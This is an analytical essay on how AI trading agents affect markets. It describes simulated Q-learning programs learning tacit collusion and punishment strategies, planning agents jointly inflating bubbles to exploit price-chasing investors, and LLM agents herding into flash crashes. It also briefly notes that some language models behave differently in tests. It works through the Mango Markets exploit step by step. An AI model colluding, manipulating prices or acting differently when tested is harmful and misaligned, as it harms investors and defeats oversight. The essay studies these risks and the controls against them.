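If both speculators buy 3, the price rises by $6 and each makes $6 a unit, or $18. But each earns more by buying 4, whether the other buys 3 or 4, so competing speculators both buy 4 and make $16 each. A cartel would have them both buy 3. Dou and colleagues call an outcome collusive, even without an agreement, if the speculators earn more than competitors would and each could still gain for one period, at the other's expense, by trading more.

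The researchers then replaced both speculators with programs that use *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error). Each program keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(*s*, *x*) is the long-run profit it expects from order size *x* in situation *s*. A situation consists of the last period's price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. The simulation rounds these to 31 prices and 10 values, so there are 3,100 situations and 46,500 estimates. After each trade, the program updates one estimate:

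new Q(*s*, *x*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *x*) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(*s*′, *x*′)]

Here π is the profit from the trade, *s*′ is the next situation, and max Q(*s*′, *x*′) is the highest estimate for any order size in that situation. The discount factor ρ (0.95 in the main experiments) makes later profits count for less. The weight α (0.01) determines how far one result moves the estimate. Suppose the old estimate is 320, the trade earns 20, and the highest estimate for the next situation is also 320. The term in square brackets is 20 + 0.95 × 320 = 324, and the estimate rises to 320.04.

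At first the programs choose order sizes almost entirely at random, then they gradually shift to picking the size with the highest estimate. The rule does not refer to other speculators.

### Two routes to collusion

When there was little noise trading and many investors ignored the news, the programs' profits were about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. The programs earned about 10 per cent more than competing traders would have, or roughly $17.50 instead of $16 in the example.

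Neither program could see the other's orders, but in a quiet market the last price revealed a lot about them. When both programs traded with restraint, the price moved only moderately toward the asset's value. The programs learned to stay restrained after a moderate move and to trade aggressively after a large one, which economists call a *price-trigger strategy*. The burst of aggressive trading lowered both programs' profits, so it acted as a punishment for trading too much.

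The researchers checked this by forcing one program to trade more for a single period. That program gained and the other lost, but in the next period both traded aggressively and both lost. An artificial shock to the noise traders' orders set off the same reaction if it moved the price far enough, while a very small shock had no effect. When the programs could no longer observe the last price, the extra profit disappeared.

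The programs learn to trade with restraint and to punish departures from it, even though they have no concept of a rival. Early on, while both choose at random, large orders earn the most, so the programs raise their estimates for large orders. As they choose at random less often, both trade aggressively, prices move sharply, and those estimates fall. Through occasional experiments, the programs then find that smaller orders do better when the last price move was moderate. Once both use smaller orders in that situation, moderate price moves become the norm and the estimates for smaller orders keep rising. After a sharp move, a large order still has the highest estimate in the table, so the programs place large orders, and this is the punishment.

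In a noisy market, this strategy fails because the last price is a poor guide to the other program's orders. The programs still earned collusive profits through what Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a program places a large buy order just as noise traders happen to buy too. The price jumps and the program loses heavily, so it sharply lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders. It then stops placing them, so no later results correct the estimate. After good luck the estimate is too high, but the program keeps placing the same order and later results correct the error. Luck affects large orders more than small ones, so the programs abandon too many large orders. When the researchers forced one program to trade more in this market, it gained, the other lost, and neither changed its behaviour afterwards.

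Collusion was weakest at moderate levels of noise, and it also weakened as the number of speculators rose beyond four or so.

These results suggest that programs with few actions can still have complex strategies. The programs choose among 15 order sizes and remember only one period, but a strategy assigns an order size to each of 3,100 situations, so there are 15 to the power of 3,100 possible strategies. Limiting the programs' actions had not prevented collusion in the quiet market, but limiting what they could observe did. Limiting observation would do little in a noisy market, where the programs hardly use the last price. It would also be hard to apply to real trading, which depends on past prices.

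None of the harm was dramatic enough to trigger a circuit breaker. In one quiet version of the market, each speculator earned about 54 per period on average, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108 in total. Prices also became less informative about the asset's value, and it became harder to trade without moving the price.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion". Colluding means having a secret agreement, he wrote, and the researchers themselves deny that there was any agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the noisy market, where each program fails to notice that it could earn more. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers might not have called that collusion either. Brown's objection is weaker for the quiet market, where each program's restraint depends on how the other reacts to the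 price. The word matters in law because competition authorities look for communication or shared intent and would find neither.

A better reason for doubt is how long the programs took to learn. Each session ran until neither program's strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods. A program that traded once a second during American market hours would need more than three years to reach even the lower figure. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them. But the programs in the experiment learned alongside each other. A firm that trains its program alone has to guess how its rivals will behave, and programs trained separately may not have compatible strategies when they trade against each other.

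Goldstein, in a 2026 paper for the European Central Bank, is more confident that the results apply to real markets. He argues that people may behave differently in a laboratory, but AI agents cannot distinguish a simulation from a real market. This is true of a program that consists of a table of 46,500 numbers. It is less convincing for language models, since there is evidence that some of them behave differently in tests. Even a program that behaves the same in both settings would face different conditions in a real market, where new firms can enter when profits are high and owners can replace a program that is doing badly.

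### Programs that plan ahead

The programs described so far react only to the current situation. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou and the same co-authors (2026) gave the speculators a planning module, which helps them anticipate how an order now will affect profits later. The new market also included *positive-feedback investors*, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

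The speculators learned to exploit these investors. Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $105. The speculators buy together until the price is well above $105, and the increase attracts investors who buy when prices rise. The speculators then sell to them at the inflated price, which eventually falls back to $105. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news.

Inflating a bubble together is harder to coordinate than trading with restraint. Once the price is far too high, each speculator does best by selling before the others. If one of them holds back at the start and no bubble forms, the others can do little to punish it. Human traders would normally need to communicate to overcome these problems, but the programs did so without exchanging messages, using a more elaborate version of the price-trigger strategy. Where many investors chased price movements, this coordination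 caused larger swings away from the asset's real value.

Unlike Navinder Sarao, who spoofed the market in 2010, the simulated speculators place only orders they would let execute, and a broker's software would treat each order as ordinary. A law that depends on intent would be even harder to apply to them than it was to Sarao.

How likely such manipulation is in practice depends on how many investors keep chasing prices after losing money that way. The simulated investors follow a fixed rule, while real ones might learn or run out of money. But new investors arrive all the time, and people manipulated prices this way long before computers.

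### One headline and 400 agents

A language model can start trading without such a training period because it has already learned from a huge amount of text. It is also likely to give many users the same answer. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market can work well even if individual traders are naive, provided that their errors are independent. But agents that run on the same model may all make the same error.

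Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured the effects such shared errors could have. They first gave 108 descriptions of a market, three times each, to each of three language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each description gave the stock, its recent prices and the agent's holding of 300 shares, and the model had to choose whether to buy, sell or hold. Half of the descriptions included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

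DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the headline, and Luna sold 77 per cent of the time. When they sold, the models nearly always sold all 300 shares. Without a headline, the models differed more. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a steep fall if its shares were already losing money. Gemini sometimes did the same, but often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares.

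Wang and Saxena then ran up to 800 agents in a simulated market for a single stock. Each agent looked at the market once every 240 seconds and bought, sold or held with probabilities measured from one of the models. That interval is roughly how long TradingAgents, the most widely used academic design, takes to reach a decision. The stock's true value was fixed at $100. Other traders bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference.

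With no agents in the market, the fake headline lowered the price by 0.1 per cent. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a flash crash, defined in the study as a fall of at least 5 per cent, in 2 per cent of runs. With 200 agents it did so in 92 per cent of runs, and with 400 agents in every run, whichever model the agents used.

Four hundred agents hold 120,000 shares. When a single seller sold that many over ten minutes, or 200 shares a second, the price fell only 2.6 per cent. Each dollar of discount attracted buyers for 80 shares a second, so a discount of $2.50 was enough. The headline reached 14 out of 15 agents. Their orders began to arrive about four minutes later and were spread over the next four minutes, at about 467 shares a second. Selling at that rate would require a discount of about $5.80 even if the orders arrived evenly. They actually arrived in lumps of 300 shares, in a market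 that became more sensitive as prices swung, and the price fell by about 9.6 per cent.

The agents could also make a crash worse without any false news. Wang and Saxena simulated a sale like the one in 2010. Without agents, the simulated sale lowered the price by 9.2 per cent. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by 17.3 per cent, because the model tends to sell when it is losing money in a falling market. With Gemini agents it fell by 10.8 per cent, and Luna agents, which ignored prices, made no difference.

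Faster models would not help. In a simulation with 400 DeepSeek agents, the 2010-sized crash deepened to 35.9 per cent when the agents made decisions every 60 seconds instead of every 240.

### Why the exchange's pause missed the crash

Wang and Saxena added the price bands that American exchanges apply to large stocks. The bands never triggered a pause in 300 runs that used the fake headline and either 200 or 400 agents. The price still fell by 8.2 per cent with 400 DeepSeek agents.

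The bands missed the crash because they follow the average price of the last five minutes, and the agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. The five-minute average is then $96.80, and the lower limit, 5 per cent below that, is $91.96. The price has fallen 8 per cent without reaching the limit.

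The real rule might do somewhat better, because its band moves only after the average has changed by at least 1 per cent, while the simulated band seems to follow the average continuously. With this delay, the price in the example would touch the lower limit after about three minutes, and the next 15 seconds would determine whether trading paused. But a slower decline would not touch the real limit either.

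In the 2010-sized crash, the price fell fast enough to trigger about two pauses per run. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the pauses reduced the fall from 17.3 to 12.9 per cent, which is still larger than the fall in the same crash without agents. Orders the agents had sent waited during each pause and went through afterwards.

### Controls outside the model

Other controls worked much better. An automatic freeze stopped the agents from placing orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall, without any input from the language model. Hard limits capped each agent's holding at 300 shares and stopped it trading once it had lost 3 per cent. The researchers also tried letting agents act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. The table gives the average deepest fall, in per cent, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

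| | Fake headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Exchange's pause | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Second source | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Hard limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The freeze acts much earlier than the price band because it compares price movements in the last minute with those normal in a calm market. It also stops only the agents, so other traders can keep buying, which they could not do during the halts of August 2015.

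With hard limits alone, 6 per cent of the headline runs still crashed, because agents sold before they had lost anything. A limit that protects one investor can also be disastrous when hundreds use it, depending on what the software does when an agent reaches it. Wang and Saxena tried a stop-loss that sold an agent's shares after a 3 per cent loss instead of stopping it from trading. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half, because each sale pushed more agents past the threshold.

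Wang and Saxena examined the code of seven trading systems, and none enforced a loss or position limit outside the language model. Every agent in the simulation had the same controls, but a real owner might not install a freeze, hoping to sell while everyone else's agents are stopped. A broker or regulator would probably have to require it.

The crash still occurred under most changes to the simulation, including mixing the three models and giving investors different instructions. The main exception was running the agents on separate cycles of between 60 and 600 seconds. With that change, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 per cent of headline runs, although 600 still did so in 97 per cent. Real agents don't share a clock, so the shared-clock result for 400 agents probably overstates the danger in a market of this size. The number of agents needed for a crash also rises in step with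 the depth of the market. A market five times deeper crashed every time with 1,500 agents. That is about 1 per cent of the agent-run accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but they would all have to hold the same stock and follow the same model.

The simulation also leaves out much of what made the 2010 crash hard to stop. It has one stock on one exchange, so trouble can't spread to funds or futures. The other traders always know that the stock is worth $100 and never stop buying below that price, which makes a quick recovery almost certain. Real traders would not know at first whether the headline was true, and some would stop trading, as many did in 2010. In calm periods, real prices also move sharply more often than the simulated ones, so a freeze this sensitive would stop agents unnecessarily more often than the study suggests.

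### Trading contests with real money

Unlike simulations, which put many agents in an artificial market, live contests put a few agents in a real market to test whether a general-purpose model trades well.

The usual test is a *backtest*, which runs a system on past prices. These tests vary in quality. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, reviewed 80 studies of trading agents and found that only 47 reported trading costs. Another problem is that language models may remember the period they are being tested on. Wang and Saxena found a clear case when they replayed a false 2013 news report that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Gemini sold in 28 per cent of cases, and most of its other replies identified the report as a hoax. When the researchers replaced Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96 per cent.

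A live contest avoids this problem because nobody knows the future prices. In the Alpha Arena contest, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks in October and November 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 per cent and a DeepSeek model about 5 per cent. Models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI lost about 31 to 63 per cent. Someone who held bitcoin over the same period would have roughly broken even.

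A 17-day contest provides almost no evidence of skill. Suppose a trader beats a benchmark by 10 percentage points a year on average, and luck typically moves the yearly result by 10 points either way. This would be an excellent record. The gain from skill grows in proportion to time, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of time. After 17 days, skill would have added about half a point, and luck would typically have moved the result by a little over two points either way. The contribution of skill would take about four years to reach twice that of luck. With six entrants, at least one is also quite likely to do well by chance.

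The contest shows that the models took large risks, since careful investors rarely gain 22 per cent or lose 63 per cent in 17 days. This finding applies only to those models with those instructions, and their makers have since released much stronger models. The contest doesn't show how the models compare with the specialised programs that professional firms use. The models can't compete at all in the fastest kind of trading. TradingAgents takes more than four minutes to make a decision, while a high-frequency trading program takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second. This supports the view that narrow systems are enough to compete, at least where speed decides who wins.

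Contests also can't show whether a winning model would cause a crash if thousands of people used it, which is the danger Wang and Saxena studied. An account of $10,000 is too small to move the price of bitcoin.

### The Bank of England and the kill switch

The Bank of England has been studying that danger. In April 2026 it told a parliamentary committee that it was running simulations to test the risks from AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The simulations covered herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once, among other risks. The committee had accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen, which the Bank denied.

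In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). She thought it unrealistic to expect a person to check every action an agent takes. The Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or *kill switch* to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown, but she did not propose a rule.

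The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, went further in September and called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (reported by Popowicz, 2026, in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude as well as amplify volatility (reported by Jakubowski, 2026, in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's assessment that month considered what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information (reported by Business Quarter, 2026, in *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

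A kill switch could stop one firm, every AI agent in the market, or all trading. European rules already require the first kind. Firms that use trading algorithms must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, though somebody at the firm has to decide to do it. Stopping every AI agent would require brokers to know which orders come from agents. Stopping all trading would be simpler, but it would also stop the people who want to buy.

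Wang and Saxena's results support using automatic controls at each broker. In their simulation, the price didn't move until the agents' orders began to arrive, about four minutes after the headline, and then crashed within minutes. That leaves an official little time to find out what is happening and press a button. Exchanges and brokers can at least make automatic controls compulsory.

Collusion would be much harder to stop with a freeze or a loss limit. The speculators in Dou and colleagues' simulations caused no sudden fall in prices and made steady profits, so neither measure would have stopped them.

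## Markets whose rules did not hold: nickel, Mango Markets and the crypto crash of October 2025

Price bands, loss limits and freezes all depend on settled rules and somebody to enforce them. The American stock market meets those conditions fairly well. The London nickel market in March 2022, the cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets in October 2022 and the crypto exchanges on 10 October 2025 met them less well. In all three cases, the software matched orders much as usual, but one of the conditions that make trading a bounded contest failed.

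### Nickel, March 2022

Metal producers and users around the world rely on prices from the London Metal Exchange (LME). Its main nickel contract is a promise to deliver the metal in three months. Someone who sells this contract without owning nickel has a *short position*, which gains if the price falls and loses if it rises. Companies can also take short positions outside the exchange, through private deals with banks.

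A clearing house called LME Clear stands between the two sides of every trade on the exchange and guarantees that each will get what it is owed. To protect itself, it collects *margin*, a deposit that grows as a position loses money. A member that is short 10,000 tonnes must deposit another $10 million each time the price rises by $1,000 a tonne. If the member can't pay, LME Clear takes over the position and must buy nickel to close it. That pushes the price up further and increases the margin that other short sellers owe.

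Nickel traded at about $27,000 to $29,000 a tonne in the days before Monday 7 March, when it closed at $48,078. The day's rise was nearly five times as large as any in the previous 20 years, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024). LME executives thought the market was still orderly, since the invasion of Ukraine and the fear of sanctions on Russia could explain the price. Later investigation pointed to a *short squeeze*, in which short sellers buy to limit their losses and their buying pushes the price higher. The short sellers included Tsingshan, a Chinese industrial company.

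The table lists the main events of the next morning, drawn from the judgment and the *Final Notice* (2025) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British markets regulator.

| London time, 8 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 a.m. | Electronic trading opens, with nickel at about $50,000 |
| 4:49 a.m. | Nickel reaches $60,000, and staff in Hong Kong switch off the price bands |
| 5:44 a.m. | $70,000 |
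| 6:08 a.m. | $101,365, the peak |
| 6:33 a.m. | $80,010 |
| 8:15 a.m. | The LME suspends nickel trading |
| 12:05 p.m. | The LME cancels every nickel trade made since midnight |

The LME's price bands were weaker than the American ones. A member whose trade fell outside the LME's bands could contact the exchange, confirm that the trade was not a mistake, and have it accepted. The only staff on duty were in Hong Kong, and they had been trained to let genuine trades through. When traders complained that the software was rejecting their orders, the staff widened the bands several times and then turned them off. They didn't tell senior managers, who found out about a day later.

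The LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, woke at about 5:30 a.m. and watched the nickel price climb. By 7:24 a.m. the clearing house had calculated that, at a price of $80,000, its members would owe another $19.75 billion by 9 a.m. It expected at least five of them to default. As far as Chamberlain knew, the LME had never had two members in default at once.

At 9 a.m. Chamberlain and more than 20 other executives met to decide what to do about the morning's trades. If the trades stood and LME Clear charged margin at the new prices, several members would probably fail. If LME Clear charged margin at Monday's closing price instead, it would require only about $570 million, too little to cover the trades if their buyers or sellers defaulted. The executives also rejected adjusting the prices, since that would bind people to deals they had never agreed to. Nobody at the meeting could say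 when the market had become disorderly, so Chamberlain chose to cancel trades back to Monday's close, the last point he trusted. Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* reported that the LME annulled trades worth $12 billion. The LME kept the nickel market shut until 16 March.

### A referee that changed the score

The hedge fund Elliott Associates had expected the price of nickel to rise and had bought options to buy it at $23,000 to $27,000 a tonne. It sold during the spike. A tonne bought at $25,000 and sold at $80,000 would make a profit of $55,000, and Elliott said the cancellation cost it about $456 million in total. Elliott sued, as did the trading firm Jane Street.

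The High Court dismissed both claims in 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in 2024. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in January 2025, and three other groups of claimants then dropped their lawsuits, according to the LME's *Judicial review* page. The LME's published rules allowed it to cancel any trade where it considered this appropriate, and legislation required it to have such a power for exceptional cases. The High Court held that the urgency excused the LME from consulting the traders who would lose money, and that Chamberlain did not need to know what had caused the spike. Elliott's agreements counted as property, as Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains, but they had been subject to the LME's power to cancel from the start.

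The LME technically followed its rules, but those rules left it to somebody's judgement whether a trade would stand and gave no figure at which cancellation would begin. *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (Tobin and Desai, 2023) quotes Elliott's objection to "an absence of trade certainty prior to settlement". This uncertainty is a greater problem for a trading program, which can learn from millions of examples how an exchange matches orders but will find almost no examples of an executive cancelling a morning's trades.

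The LME also had a stake in the outcome. Its sister company, LME Clear, guaranteed the trades as a party to every cleared contract and would have had to deal with the defaults. The High Court found that the LME had acted for the market as a whole and not to favour the short sellers, but the exchange was still less independent of the outcome than a referee normally is.

In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million for poor controls and training, not for cancelling the trades. It was the FCA's first fine for an exchange of this kind. The FCA found that the price had risen faster overnight than the bands would have allowed if they had worked as designed. In a response quoted in Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025), the LME pointed out that the FCA had not found that the bands could have prevented the underlying disorder.

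Both points are fair. Price bands would have slowed the squeeze, but the short sellers would still have needed to buy. The FCA itself considered the biggest cause of the price swings to be large private positions, held mostly outside the exchange. The LME could not see these positions at the time, but now requires weekly reports of them.

The exchange has also added a daily price limit of 15 per cent from the previous close. Under that limit, nickel could have risen from $28,919 at Friday's close in March 2022 to at most about $33,300 on Monday and $38,200 on Tuesday. A short position of 10,000 tonnes would then have lost at most about $93 million over the two days. At $80,000 a tonne, it lost $511 million. The limit would have given short sellers and their banks time to arrange loans, but it would also have stopped those who wanted to close their positions from buying the nickel to do so.

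### Mango Markets, October 2022

The LME could at least identify who had traded and tell them to reverse the deal. Mango Markets was a *decentralised finance* platform, meaning that programs on a blockchain held customers' money and carried out transactions. Customers could trade and could also borrow against their holdings. The software valued each customer's holdings at current prices and calculated how much that customer could withdraw.

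In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from the crypto platform Mango Markets. He traded with himself in contracts on the platform's own token, MNGO, whose price rose more than 1,000 per cent in 20 minutes, according to *Judge Overturns Convictions in Mango Markets Exploiter’s Crypto Fraud Case*. He then borrowed against the gain.

This example of the manoeuvre uses invented round numbers of about the right size. A trader opens two accounts and puts $5 million in each. Account A sells account B a futures contract on 400 million tokens at 4 cents each. The trader has gained nothing so far, because any gain in one account is matched by a loss in the other.

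The trader now buys the token heavily on other exchanges. Few people trade it, so a few million dollars can raise the price from 4 cents to 44. Account B has gained 40 cents on each of 400 million tokens, or $160 million. Account A has lost the same amount but contains only $5 million, and the trader abandons it. If the platform lends up to 70 per cent of the value of a gain, the trader can use account B to withdraw $112 million in other cryptocurrencies, which belong to the platform's other customers.

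When the buying stops, the token drops back to 4 cents and the gain in account B disappears. The trader has lost $10 million in deposits and perhaps another $4 million on tokens bought at inflated prices, but is still $98 million ahead.

Mango Markets allowed customers to open contracts, buy tokens and borrow against profits, all of which were ordinary actions. But by combining them, a customer could influence the price that determined how much they could borrow. A designer who checks each action separately may miss this weakness. Limiting customers to a few actions did not protect Mango, just as it had not kept the strategies of Dou and colleagues' simulated speculators simple.

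Hard limits can still be useful. If the platform had refused to lend more than $5 million in total against gains on its own token, the loss could not have exceeded $5 million, whatever trick produced the gains. To set such a cap, the designer would have had to notice that the token's price was easy to move, but would not have had to foresee the trick.

### Whether the code was the rulebook

Eisenberg called his trades a successful and legal strategy. His lawyers argued that he had broken no law because Mango Markets had allowed the trades, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. Their argument is a version of "code is law", the view that anything the software permits is allowed. He did return about $67 million in a settlement, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025).

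A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) describes the case as the first in America tied to cryptocurrency manipulation. In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned the verdicts. He threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district, so that ruling did not decide whether the trades were illegal manipulation.

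The judge's reasons for acquitting Eisenberg on the third charge, wire fraud, bear on what counts as a rule. Fraud requires a false statement, and the judge could not find one. The platform had no terms of service, and there was no evidence that pressing the "borrow" button amounted to a promise to repay. Eisenberg had not misstated the value of his collateral either, because the software calculated it.

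Prosecutors appealed that December. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports their arguments. They say that "borrow" means to take something and give it back, and that the platform's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They also deny that the software was beyond human control, because people could change or pause the platform and did so in response to Eisenberg's scheme.

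The prosecutors seem right about the pause, so Mango did have a kind of referee. But the referee acted after the money had gone and could not reverse a withdrawal the way the LME reversed a trade. The judge's ruling is narrower than the principle that "code is law". It rests partly on the absence of written terms, which a platform can easily add. Until a platform does so, its customers and designers may have different rules in mind, and a profit-seeking program will follow the rules the software enforces.

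### Forced selling on 10 October 2025

Most crypto trading venues offer a contract called a *perpetual future*, which follows the price of a cryptocurrency and never expires. Traders can hold positions larger than their deposits. A trader who deposits $10,000 might hold $100,000 of bitcoin contracts, which is leverage of 10 to 1.

The venue closes the position by force once the deposit has nearly run out. This is called *liquidation*. If the trader must always have at least 1 per cent of the position's current value left, a position with leverage *L* reaches liquidation when the price has fallen by a fraction *d*, where

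1/*L* − *d* = 0.01 × (1 − *d*).

At leverage of 10 to 1, a price fall of about 9 per cent is enough to trigger the liquidation of a customer who has bet on a rise. At 20 to 1 it takes 4 per cent, and at 50 to 1 only 1 per cent. The venue liquidates the customer's position by selling it, which may push the price down to the level at which it must liquidate the next customer. Clearing houses feared the same spiral in the opposite direction in nickel, with forced buying pushing the price up.

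If the price falls too fast, the venue can't sell the losing position in time. Suppose one trader has bet $100,000 on a rise, with a deposit of $10,000, and another has bet $100,000 on a fall. The price drops 15 per cent before the venue finds a buyer. The first trader has lost $15,000 but deposited only $10,000, so there is $5,000 too little to pay the second trader's winnings. Venues keep an insurance fund for such gaps. When the fund runs short or the venue won't spend more of it, the venue closes the winning position too, which is called *automatic deleveraging*. In this example, it closes the position at a price 10 per cent below the starting price, so the winner gets $10,000 instead of $15,000.

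The winner loses $5,000 and any profit from a further fall. The damage can be worse for a trader who bet on a fall only as a hedge. Someone who owns $100,000 of bitcoin and has bet the same amount against it has almost no risk. If the venue closes the bet during a crash, the trader is left with $100,000 of unprotected bitcoin and may have to sell it. A rule meant to keep the venue solvent can therefore add to the selling.

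On Friday 10 October 2025 President Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 earlier in the day to $105,000 or lower, depending on the exchange, and many smaller tokens lost more than half their value within an hour. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million accounts. This was the largest total on record, and CoinGlass thought the true total was probably higher because some venues don't report every liquidation. The figure measures the size of the positions, not the money traders lost. At an average leverage of 10 to 1, traders would have deposited about $1.9 billion to hold $19 billion of positions.

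Several venues closed winning positions automatically, including Hyperliquid, a large blockchain-based exchange. Prices also differed between venues. USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the biggest exchange, but stayed near a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued its customers' collateral at its own price, so it liquidated some customers who would have been safe at another exchange's price. It later paid about $283 million in compensation. Like the LME, Binance changed payoffs after the fact, but it used its own money.

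### What a common halt might have changed

American shares fared far better than crypto, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference a trading halt would have made. The S&P 500 fell 2.7 per cent that Friday, closed before the tariff announcement, and rose about 1.6 per cent on Monday, after the president had softened his tone. It never came near the 7 per cent fall that triggers its circuit breakers, and trading stopped only because the market closed for the weekend. American investors also usually have to put up at least half the price of the shares they buy, so a fall that wipes out a crypto trader with leverage of 10 to 1 costs a shareholder at most a fifth of the deposit. And shares in 500 large companies are less volatile than bitcoin in any week.

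Nickel is a closer match. There too, traders could not cover their losing positions, and forcibly closing them would have moved the price further against everyone on the same side. One exchange, the LME, controlled the main contract, so it could stop trading for eight days. During that time, Tsingshan's banks arranged support, and LME members met the one margin call made on 8 March. Nobody could declare such a pause across all the crypto venues. If one venue had stopped alone, its customers would have been unable to sell or hedge there while prices kept falling elsewhere.

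The delay in nickel helped partly because a few large companies and a few banks could use it to negotiate. A week's pause would have done less for the 1.6 million small accounts in the crypto crash, many of which had no lender to call. The crypto venues also settled the matter more quickly and predictably than the LME did. Their rules for closing winning positions were public and automatic, whereas Elliott had to wait for an executive's decision and then spent almost three years litigating it. But the venues had no way to stop liquidations from triggering further liquidations across all of them at once.

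### The case that finance has no fixed rules

The nickel squeeze began in private deals, the Mango manoeuvre depended on prices at other exchanges, and the crypto liquidations spread from venue to venue. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) suggest in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that trouble of this kind is to be expected, because the financial system is infinitely complex and the people in it keep changing how it works.

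AI does particularly well, in their view, when it knows the rules in advance or can learn them from data. Financial regulation keeps changing because banks and funds look for ways around each new rule. Some banks that appeared to have the most capital before 2008 failed because that capital turned out to be illusory or too small. Nobody announces beforehand how they will respond to a rule or a crisis, and they may not know themselves, so their reactions are missing from the data an AI system learns from. Crises are also rare, occurring about every 43 years in a typical rich country, and each differs from the last in its details.

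Danielsson and Uthemann argue that financial firms maximise profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, but care most about survival on the remaining day. A short seller facing ruin will buy nickel at almost any price, which makes no sense for someone maximising profit. A program trained on the 999 days would have learned to treat its opponents as profit maximisers, which is wrong on the last day. The same facts can also lead to either calm or a rush to sell on that day, because each firm does best by staying calm if it expects the others to stay calm, and by selling first if it expects them to sell.

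Danielsson's *Artificial Intelligence and the Stability of Markets* contrasts finance with the game of Go, which a program mastered because its rules are clearly stated. Danielsson also notes that exploiting the system is easier than supervising it, because supervisors have to watch everything while an exploiter needs only one gap, as Eisenberg did at Mango Markets.

The stronger part of this argument is that the players change the rules and the list of possible moves as they go, which no Go player can do. Complexity is a weaker reason, since Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the observable universe and is still a bounded contest. Danielsson's claim that AI can't reason about outcomes it hasn't seen is also dated. A language model can work through an unfamiliar squeeze step by step, though it still has no access to private positions or to plans nobody has made yet.

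A defender of trading as a bounded contest can reply that a program competes on one venue, not against the whole financial system. The venue has a list of valid orders and a published matching rule, which stay the same even when the system around them is changing. Danielsson accepts something similar. He thinks AI is well suited to managing a single bank's risks and checking whether firms follow clear rules. His doubts are about the stability of the financial system as a whole.

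The reply is sound for small positions held briefly. Private deals and the banks behind its rivals matter little to a program that buys 100 shares and sells them a second later. The reply gets weaker as positions grow and last longer. Elliott built up its options over months and had enough at stake for a clearing house's solvency to affect whether it got paid. A venue is also less self-contained than its software makes it look if it takes prices from elsewhere, as Mango did, or if its customers have large debts it can't see.

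### What comes with a market and what people have to maintain

Of the four conditions, the short list of actions comes closest to holding in every electronic market. Software can only process the kinds of messages it was written to handle, so every venue has such a list, including Mango Markets. But the list limits only what a trader can do in one step, not what several steps can achieve together. Designers have to keep those combined effects within bounds, and they have to redo that work each time a venue accepts a new kind of collateral or a new source of prices.

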